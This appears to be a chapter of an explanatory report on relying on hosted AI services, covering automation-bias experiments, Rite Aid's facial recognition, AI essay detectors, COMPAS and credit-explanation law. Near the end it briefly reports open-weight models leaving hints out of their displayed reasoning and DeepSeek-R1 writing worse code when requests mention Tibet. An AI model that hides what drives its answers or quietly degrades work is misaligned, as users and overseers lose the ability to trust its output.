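It follows that raising E(*x*) to the power *w* gives E(*w* × *x*). This is enough for the logistic regression in the spam example. The user sends encrypted word counts, and the provider uses its weights to calculate the encrypted sum **w**·**x** + β. The user then decrypts the result, 2.6, and converts it to the score of 0.93, without the provider learning the words or the score.

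A language model needs billions of multiplications for each token, along with other steps that these schemes handle badly, so running one this way takes much more computation. PUMA, a 2023 research system, used a related method that splits the data among three computers whose owners must not cooperate. It took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours, and a system 100 times faster would still need 15 minutes. Encrypted computing is therefore realistic for simple risk scores but not for conversations with a large language model.

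#### Running the model oneself

Users who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't have to send the data to anyone. A model with 30 billion weights takes about 30 gigabytes of memory if each weight uses 8 bits, which fits on a single large graphics chip. The user has to pay for the chip and the staff to look after it, which is easier to justify if the chip is busy most of the day. The user also becomes responsible for security, and a badly protected office server may be easier to break into than a large provider's. Renting a computer from a cloud company costs less at first, but the data then goes to that company.

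Self-hosting also rules out GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and other models without public weights. A firm can still use these hosted models for some of its work if it processes its sensitive records with a local model and sends out only the rest.

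## What happens when people act on the output without checking it?

When people act on a service's output without checking it, they also act on its errors. Few organisations intend this, and most expect an employee, such as a doctor, shop assistant or lecturer, to notice when the service is wrong before the output affects anyone. In experiments, people in this position often accept wrong answers that they had the means to reject.

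Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's answer against the available evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, traces the idea to aviation research. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them.

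### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
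|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the AI system was simulated, so the study does not measure how doctors respond to a product they use every day.

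AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. The radiologists also spent less time looking at those images.

In January 2026, Shaw and Nave reported three experiments on advice from a language model. In the first, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short justification.

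Participants consulted ChatGPT on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to ChatGPT solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Although about half the advice was wrong, people with access rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those working alone.

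The 79.8% figure overstates the influence of the bad advice, because many participants would have given the tempting answer without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though it includes puzzles where participants never asked for advice.

A trial in Pakistan found a similar effect among doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

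The doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap of 11.6 points across all six implies a gap of about 23 points on the altered ones. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

### Good advice that people ignore

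People can also underuse good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of a group of American doctors access to a language model and left the rest with their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 participants. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

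The doctors had access to a model that did better than they did, but they gained almost nothing from it. They may have rejected correct suggestions or asked less useful questions than the researchers did when testing the model alone.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, when people missed out on good advice, it was mostly because they didn't ask for it. They consulted ChatGPT on only 54.4% of the puzzles for which it would have given the right answer.

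A later experiment with 450 people tested payment and feedback as a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

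Many users of hosted services get no such feedback. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

### Does a human reviewer help?

A reviewer reduces errors only by correcting more answers than they spoil. Let *e* be the share of the service's answers that are wrong, *a* the share of those wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, and *b* the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects. Suppose the reviewer always replaces a rejected wrong answer with the right one, which is the best case, and a rejected right answer with a wrong one. Review then reduces errors only if

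*a* × *e* > *b* × (1 − *e*).

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants corrected about 20% of wrong answers (*a*) and spoiled 7.3% of right ones (*b*). If a service with a 10% error rate gave 1,000 answers, a reviewer with the same rates would correct 20 of the 100 wrong answers and spoil 66 of the 900 right ones. Errors would rise from 100 to 146. Such a reviewer would help only if the service was wrong more than about 27% of the time. With payment and feedback, that threshold falls to about 16%.

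These participants were solving puzzles with advice that was wrong about half the time, so professional reviewers might behave differently. But the inequality applies to them too, so the more accurate a service is, the more selective a reviewer has to be to improve on it.

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from one of the two systems. In an earlier summary of the study, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, so they often overruled it.

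EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A reviewer who reads one recommendation at a time might find each reasonable, even if the system treats men and women differently across hundreds of applications.

Showing the reviewer the system's reasons does not reliably solve the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The stated reasons may also be false, as in the bouncer example above.

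A warning about the particular case seems to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT on six cases, with errors planted in three of its recommendations. Half the doctors also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and saw a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

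A user could cross-check the output with other language models without knowing how the service works. However, those models may be better at spotting errors that researchers planted than ordinary mistakes, which the models might make themselves.

Reviewers are also useful when they can get information the service doesn't have. A doctor can examine the patient, a shop assistant can ask for identification and a lecturer can ask to see a student's drafts. This only helps if they look at the evidence and have the authority to act on it.

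### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, used facial recognition in some of its stores between 2012 and 2020, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023). Two outside companies operated the technology for it. Most of what is publicly known about the technology's use comes from a complaint the FTC (2023) filed in federal court. The complaint's claims remain allegations because Rite Aid settled the case.

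The system worked as follows:

1. Rite Aid built a database of at least tens of thousands of people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. It told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".
2. Cameras photographed customers in the stores, and the software compared their faces with those in the database.
3. If the confidence score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its suppliers, employees received an alert on their phones. It generally showed both photographs and an instruction, but not the score.
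4. For most people in the database, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

In its contract, the first supplier made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability of the product" and disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It added in some alerts that the user bore the entire risk. The second supplier described each match in its alerts as "probable" and advised discretion.

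Despite these warnings, Rite Aid did not ask the first supplier whether anyone had tested the system's accuracy. It tried the system in a few stores without measuring how many matches were false, then expanded it to more stores. When it changed suppliers, it again did not ask for test results. It never checked whether accuracy varied with race or gender. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

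Rite Aid also gave the system poor photographs. The first supplier had told the company that good photographs were extremely important, but employees often added blurred or badly lit ones, including stills from security cameras. Even a good test result from the supplier would have been a poor guide to the system's accuracy on such pictures.

The false matches were easy to find. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the database. One photograph led to over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores in five days. Another, from a store in the Bronx, led to more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the alerts for the Bronx photograph, and every outcome they recorded was a bad match.

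Rite Aid could have found these patterns without access to the algorithm by comparing the times and places of the alerts. The company required employees to record the outcome of every alert, but they did so for only about a third, so it could not calculate how often the system was wrong.

Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of other people and called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman because the system had matched her with a picture that they themselves described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". If that alert showed both photographs, as most did, the employees could see evidence against the match, and their call would be a clear example of automation bias.

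The FTC said in its announcement that false matches were more likely in stores in communities where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Its complaint contains less direct evidence for this. The FTC reported there that alerts in those stores were more likely to have low confidence scores and that such alerts were more often false, but it gave no error rates. Rite Aid also used the system unevenly. About 80% of all its stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, compared with only about 40% of the stores with facial recognition.

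Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition (Zahn, 2023, *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*). The FTC named neither supplier as a defendant, and the disclaimers gave Rite Aid no defence. In its later guidance for businesses, the FTC cited the first supplier's disclaimer as a warning that Rite Aid had ignored.

### Students accused of using AI

Australian Catholic University used Turnitin's hosted detector, which estimates how much of a student's text an AI program wrote. In 2024 the university recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct, about 90% of them involving AI, according to internal documents described in Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about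 a quarter of all referrals after investigation.

One of those accused was Madeleine, a 22-year-old nursing student. She was on her final-year placement and applying for jobs when she received an email titled "Academic Integrity Concern", according to RNZ (2025), which republished an investigation by Australia's ABC News. The university asked her for a written explanation. It took six months to clear her, during which her transcript read "results withheld". She believes the delay had harmed her by the time she was cleared.

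Turnitin had warned that its AI-writing detector "may not always be accurate" and that universities should not use it as the only basis for action against a student. But NDTV's *Australian university caught using AI to wrongly accuse students of cheating* reports that Australian Catholic University's case against students rested on a single AI-generated report and that students had to prove their innocence. If so, the university was using the detector in the way Turnitin had advised against.

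An AI detector's score is hard for a student to dispute. A plagiarism report identifies an earlier text that anyone can compare with the essay, but a detector gives only a percentage, so the student can't show where the detector went wrong. An innocent student can offer drafts and notes, but only if they have kept them.

The figures do not fully support the headlines about wrongly accused students. Some students whose cases were dismissed may have used AI, but there was too little evidence to prove it. Some findings of guilt may also have been wrong, especially if students had to prove their innocence. If the disputed totals are right and a quarter of the AI cases were dismissed, there were about 1,350 dismissals.

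Australian Catholic University's *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025), a notice to staff dated March 12, announced that the university would turn the indicator off from March 17 as a pilot. Staff would no longer see the AI percentages but would keep Turnitin's similarity report, which looks for copied text. Y94 reports that the university abandoned the detector that month because it was ineffective.

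The University of Melbourne had the same problem as ACU. Its student union told Farrago, a student magazine, that many allegations in the months after the university introduced the detector in 2023 were based only on the detector's score. The university now requires staff to consider other evidence before reporting a student, and the union accepts that training and policy changes in 2025 helped.

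Both suppliers' warnings were general. A warning attached to every output gives a busy employee no reason to doubt one output more than another, though it may help the supplier in a dispute.

### Secret scores in American courts

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score at sentencing even though the way it was calculated was secret, but the court limited how such scores could be used. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A court report included his scores from COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool discussed earlier, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

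Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the maker treated its method as a trade secret and he could not test the scores' accuracy. The court disagreed, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the scores and that the judge had other grounds for the same sentence.

The court ruled that judges may not use COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also explain which other factors support the sentence. Reports that include the scores must carry written cautions, one of which is that the maker keeps secret how it calculates them.

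The argument about checking the inputs is weak because correct inputs do not show that a model weighs them sensibly. Marx and colleagues found that many defendants would get a different prediction from an almost equally accurate model. Like the reviewers described above, judges who read the cautions know that a score may be wrong but not whether a particular score is.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in Texas was more sceptical of secrecy. The school district had bought scores that rated teachers by their pupils' test results, and it used them to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The supplier, SAS, kept its software secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. The district would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because that meant rerunning the analysis, which could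 change other teachers' scores.

The judge dismissed some of the teachers' claims but let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but reasoned that if the secrecy made fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to end the policy of relying on the scores. The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

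The Houston ruling did not finally establish that the district had broken the law. Both cases also depended on constitutional limits on public bodies, which generally don't apply to a private lender or employer.

### Refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. The regulation that implements the Act requires the principal reasons for the decision. If the lender uses a scoring system, the regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors the system scored.

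In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in Circular 2022-03 that a lender can't escape the duty to give reasons because its model is too complicated or opaque to understand. It also warned that lenders using a second method to explain a model's decisions must be able to check that those explanations are accurate. A lender that buys a score from a hosted service may therefore have to give reasons that only the provider can supply, and may have no way to verify them.

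A lender's duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself. The circular only interprets the law, and the Bureau can withdraw it without changing the Act. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, so a lender should check the circular's current status before relying on it.

### Credit scores at the EU's highest court

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, for example when the person explicitly consents. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on how the article applies when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

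The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score. It gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. It was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's action counted as the decision, because the applicant could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which normally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

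The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that has the knowledge. A decision may also still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs it, which makes sense given how often reviewers follow the advice they receive. But the Court did not specify how much reliance is enough, so national courts must decide that from the facts.

A second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), dealt with what an explanation must contain. A mobile-phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, clear enough for her to understand which of her data had affected the result and how. Telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not.

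Companies can't refuse to give an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the person's rights against the company's. This partly solves the problem of false explanations, because the regulator or court can compare the stated reasons with the method. The applicant still can't make this comparison and has to rely on someone with enough time and expertise.

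### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider of a system and its "deployer", the organisation that uses it. For high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, deployers have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
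- make sure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, so far as they control it;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if they believe it presents a serious risk;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

Public bodies and some private ones, including those that score people's credit, must also assess how such a system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. Providers must tell deployers how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act names automation bias as something those people should be aware of, but the experiments above suggest that awareness alone won't do much.

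These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Several of the duties match what Rite Aid allegedly failed to do, and its kind of facial recognition would probably count as high-risk. It is less clear whether an essay detector would, because the Act lists systems that detect forbidden behaviour by students "during tests", which may not include checks on coursework submitted later.

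The Act can also treat a firm as the provider of an AI system if the firm uses a general-purpose language model for a high-risk task that the model's maker did not intend, such as ranking job applicants. The firm then has to document how the system works and show that it is accurate enough, although it may have only black-box access to the model. The original provider would normally have to help with information and technical access. But that duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the firm could be answerable for a model that only the provider can inspect.

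## How do these hazards compare with those of opaque models in general?

Many of the hazards described so far have little to do with hosting. A model that a firm trains and runs itself can also be inaccurate on the firm's own cases, give badly calibrated scores and mislead the people who check its answers. Hosting adds the risk that the provider will change the model, swap it for a cheaper one, keep the data or close the service. In both cases somebody can't see how the model works, but for different reasons, which need different remedies.

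### Why a person can't see how a model works

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A loan model shows how they differ:

- Secrecy. The lender uses a logistic regression with five weights and refuses to publish them. Disclosure would solve the problem.
- Lack of technical literacy. The lender publishes the weights, but an applicant can't tell from them why she was refused. Someone with training could explain it to her.
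- The scale at which learned models work. The lender switches to a neural network and publishes all of its million weights. An expert can now recalculate any score but still can't give a reason for it that a person would understand.

In the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that matters for judging its results. It is essentially opaque to that person if human limits make it impossible ever to know all this. The secret five-weight formula is opaque to the applicant but not essentially so, since she could learn it in an afternoon. The million-weight network is much more likely to be essentially opaque to her.

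Humphreys also described opaque processes as too fast for people to follow. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed is not the obstacle, since even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch but anyone can check it afterwards. A large program is opaque because checking every step could take longer than a lifetime, and because someone who had checked them all might still not understand how they work together.

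Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of literacy, and asks what a skilled person with full access can know. She separates three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rule that turns inputs into outputs. For the loan model, this means knowing how much each feature raises or lowers the score.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the rule. A lender might know the formula perfectly but not realise that one piece of code treats a blank income field as zero.
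- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware. The formula and the code might both be correct, but one night the file arrives with monthly incomes in the column for annual ones.

Any of the three can exist without the others. An applicant refused because of the faulty file would learn nothing useful from the formula or the code. The owner of a neural network can trace every calculation in a run and still not know what rule the network has learned.

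Users of a hosted service can recover some functional transparency by testing, as Yao and colleagues did when they plotted Google's circular boundary. They have almost no way to get run transparency. When Anthropic's systems misrouted requests in 2025, only Anthropic could tell customers which kind of server had answered them.

### Four arrangements compared

The table assumes that the user runs the first three models on its own computers and keeps a copy.

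| Can the user... | Simple model the user built | Neural network the user trained | Downloaded open-weight model | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fix the version? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the provider offers fixed versions and keeps its word |
| repeat a result? | Yes | Yes, apart from small numerical differences between machines | Yes, if the user also fixes the software, the settings and the random choices | Not reliably |
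| inspect the internals? | Yes, and understand them | Yes, but not fully understand them | Yes, but not fully understand them | No |
| know the training data? | Yes | Yes | Usually only what the maker discloses | Only if the user supplied it |
| keep the data private? | Yes, if its computers are secure | Yes, if its computers are secure | Yes, if its computers are secure | Only as far as the provider's promises and security hold |
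| keep using the model? | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the licence | Until the provider withdraws it |

The neural-network column applies only to a network the user trains from scratch. Many firms start from a downloaded model and train it a little further on their own records, so they also inherit training data they know little about.

Hosting makes the clearest difference to hazards involving versions, privacy and continued use. A provider can change a hosted model, or substitute another, without telling users. Neither hazard has a real equivalent for a model stored on the user's own disk, though a user can still download a mislabelled copy.

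A model that the user can read gives its owner a better chance of finding out why it went wrong, but it does not remove the other hazards. Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions even among linear models. A lender that fits a simple formula to customers from one region can be just as wrong about another region as a hosted service. Screening for a rare condition produces mostly false alarms whoever owns the model, and a reviewer can approve a wrong answer from a spreadsheet without checking it.

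### What a downloaded model still hides

People who download an open-weight model get the weights but usually not the training data, so they can't easily check whether the data included a published test or covered people like their own customers. A few makers publish their training data, but it is far more text than anyone could read.

Having a model's weights does not explain its answers either. CrowdStrike had DeepSeek-R1's weights but could only guess why the model wrote worse code when a request mentioned Tibet. Young's tests also used only open-weight models, and these often left hints out of their displayed reasoning.

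Someone who downloads a model can still use the white-box methods described earlier, which a user of a hosted service normally cannot. Most importantly, the downloaded model stays the same, so a user who finds a strange answer in March can investigate the same model in September.

### Where hosting may help

A fixed copy also keeps its faults. A provider can correct an error once for all its customers, while a firm that runs its own copy has to notice the problem, find a repair, install it and test the result. The firm can also introduce new faults. Wang and colleagues found that even companies whose business is running models often depart from a model's official prompt format, and a firm with one part-time engineer could easily do the same by mistake.

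A large provider can afford security specialists who watch its systems all day, but it is also a more valuable target because it holds many customers' data. Keeping the software secret adds little protection. Scientific American notes that hackers learned to rebuild hidden software by observing how it behaved, and then looked for weaknesses in the copy, although many programmers had expected such software to be safe from attack.

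A service with many customers also has many people who might notice a fault. Users complained about Claude for weeks before Anthropic found the causes, and a firm with a private copy would have had only its own odd answers as evidence. But even many users can miss a fault. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages and got different results. The comparison exposed coding errors that other users of the packages had not noticed. Customers of a hosted service can make a similar comparison by sending the same inputs to a competitor. A disagreement shows that at least one service is wrong, but not which one.

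### COMPAS, a secret model that may be simple

People often assume that a secret model must be too complex to understand. COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool in *State v. Loomis*, is probably a counterexample. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out part of its formula from the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The developer, Northpointe, which trades as equivant, had published this equation in its guide for practitioners:

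violent risk score = −(*w* × age) − (*w* × age at first arrest) + (*w* × history of violence) + (*w* × vocational and educational problems) + (*w* × history of noncompliance).

Each *w* is a secret weight, which may differ from term to term. The last three terms are subscales, which combine the answers to several questions.

Rudin and her co-authors reasoned that only the two age terms can lower the score. Among people of a given age, the lowest possible score should therefore belong to someone first arrested at that age who has the least risky answers to everything else. The lower edge of a plot of everyone's scores against age should then show the effect of age alone, and according to the published equation, it should be a straight line.

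The violent score fell with age, but more slowly at older ages. Each extra year lowered it by 0.205 up to the age of about 22, by 0.070 between 22 and 34, and by 0.026 after 48, so a year mattered about eight times as much for a teenager as for someone of 50.

The method depends on finding people with the least risky answers at most ages, and the researchers could only partly check that they had. They had no data on the 12 vocational and educational items, for example, and fitted the violent-score curve to just 92 people. They acknowledge that only the developer can confirm their reconstruction.

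#### How the secrecy misled outside researchers

ProPublica reported that African-American defendants got higher COMPAS scores even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. But its analysis divided ages into three broad bands and treated everyone in a band alike. If scores fall steeply with age within a band, a group that is younger on average will have higher scores for that reason, and the difference will look like an effect of race.

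When Rudin and colleagues allowed for the curve, adding race barely improved their predictions of the rest of the score. For the violent score, the typical error of their best method fell from 0.452 to 0.443. They conclude that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history. This doesn't show that the scores treat groups equally. Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

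The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) reports that law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin had earlier estimated that age accounts for about 60% of the violent score. Rudin and colleagues dispute the method, which assumed straight-line effects and lacked many of the inputs. If age is correlated with the missing inputs, the estimate will overstate or understate its effect. Both teams still found that the score depends heavily on age, which a judge might prefer to treat as a reason for leniency.

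Criminal history seemed to matter surprisingly little. One defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible violent score, 1 out of 10. Rudin and colleagues could not tell whether this was a typing error, a fault in the calculation or the formula working as designed. They argue that if 1% of entries are wrong, a questionnaire with over 100 questions will contain several errors for almost everyone, but this is an exaggeration. With 137 questions, the average would be 1.4 errors, and about a quarter of people would have none. The violent score uses at most 26 of the items, so about 23% of people would have an error that could affect it, which is still a lot for a score that a judge may see.

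#### The developer's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote them as calling the published equation "a clearly informal description" for practitioners. Jackson and Mendoza said the guide containing it was not the place to discuss how the model transforms its variables. They also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges, and that every agency using the tool already has full access to its variables and scoring logic.

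The developer's first point largely amounts to conceding the argument about age, since a transformed age could easily produce a curve. When the researchers repeated part of their analysis with arrests, the effect of criminal history became somewhat clearer, so the developer's second objection was fair. On access, Rudin and colleagues answer that an agency can see the scoring logic but the defendant cannot.

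The number of inputs was also in dispute. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different paper, equivant denied that the risk assessment used 137 inputs and put the number at six. The figures may be compatible, because six combined inputs could contain many separate answers. The company also welcomed the finding that a two-question scale predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, and took it as confirmation that COMPAS is accurate. It suspected that overfitting made the two-question scale look better than it was. That is unlikely to explain much, because a rule with two inputs can fit little of the noise in a large sample.

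Rudin and colleagues say the developer described COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small number of transformed variables. If so, its opacity comes almost entirely from secrecy, and publishing a page of numbers would remove most of it. Other researchers have found one-sentence rules that predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS. One predicts rearrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend using this rule, but anyone can see what it does and challenge it.

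An organisation can test a secret formula without obtaining it. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* describes how a jail in New Mexico had COMPAS tested on its own inmates. Jackson and Mendoza carried out the jail's previous validation, in 2020. If they are the same two people who replied for Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, that validation was not external.

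### When many organisations rely on one service

An applicant wrongly refused by one lender can usually try another. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three refuse only one good applicant in 8,000 (0.05³). If they buy scores from the same service and use the same cut-off, all three refuse the same one in 20. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so no lender would discover the difference by testing its own accuracy.

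Economists and computer scientists call this dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can harm the organisations too, even when the shared algorithm is better than any of their own methods and nothing breaks down.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one person from a pool of three applicants, one excellent and two poor, and choose in random order. A hosted algorithm ranks the excellent applicant first 65% of the time, second 10% and last 25%. Each firm's recruiters rank that applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%, and the two teams' mistakes are independent.

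If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its first and second choices, so one of them gets the excellent applicant 75% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm hires the excellent applicant half the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiters choose between the excellent applicant and one poor one, and prefer the excellent one 62.5% of the time. The combined chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%. The second firm does better with recruiters because they make a new judgment, whereas the algorithm's second choice comes from the same ranking that put a poor applicant first.

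Each firm still has a reason to buy the algorithm:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Firm uses recruiters | 35.9% | 40.6% |

The table shows a firm's own chance of hiring the excellent applicant. The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it, and each has a 37.5% chance instead of 40.6%.

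The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that such losses may generally be limited. The paper sets an upper bound on how much total welfare a hiring market with shared advice can lose when everyone acts selfishly, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves open whether this holds in other models of monoculture. Total welfare can also be high even when every employer rejects the same few people, so the result is more reassuring for employers than for applicants.

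#### Do competing services fail on the same cases?

Using different providers helps only if they make different mistakes. Toups and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined whether they do, using the *HAPI* records of commercial services. They compared three services for each of three kinds of input (images, speech and text) across 11 datasets, and looked for cases that every service gets wrong, called systemic failures. In every setting, the services tended to succeed or fail together.

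Competition did little to help the people whom every service failed. When one service improved, only 10% of its newly correct answers, on average, were for cases that all its rivals got wrong. Some shared failures are inevitable, because a blurred photograph or a mumbled word is hard for any system. A customer who switches provider after a failure therefore cannot assume that the next one will succeed. In *HAPI*, Chen and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between American, French and German accents at all three speech recognition services they tested, and Google's gap widened as its overall accuracy improved.

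Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public collections of test results, and 20 models on judging CVs. Pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer, especially if both were accurate. Better models may be becoming more alike, though the questions that accurate models still get wrong are also mostly the hardest and most misleading ones. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A firm that buys from two companies to spread its risk may therefore get much the same answers from both.

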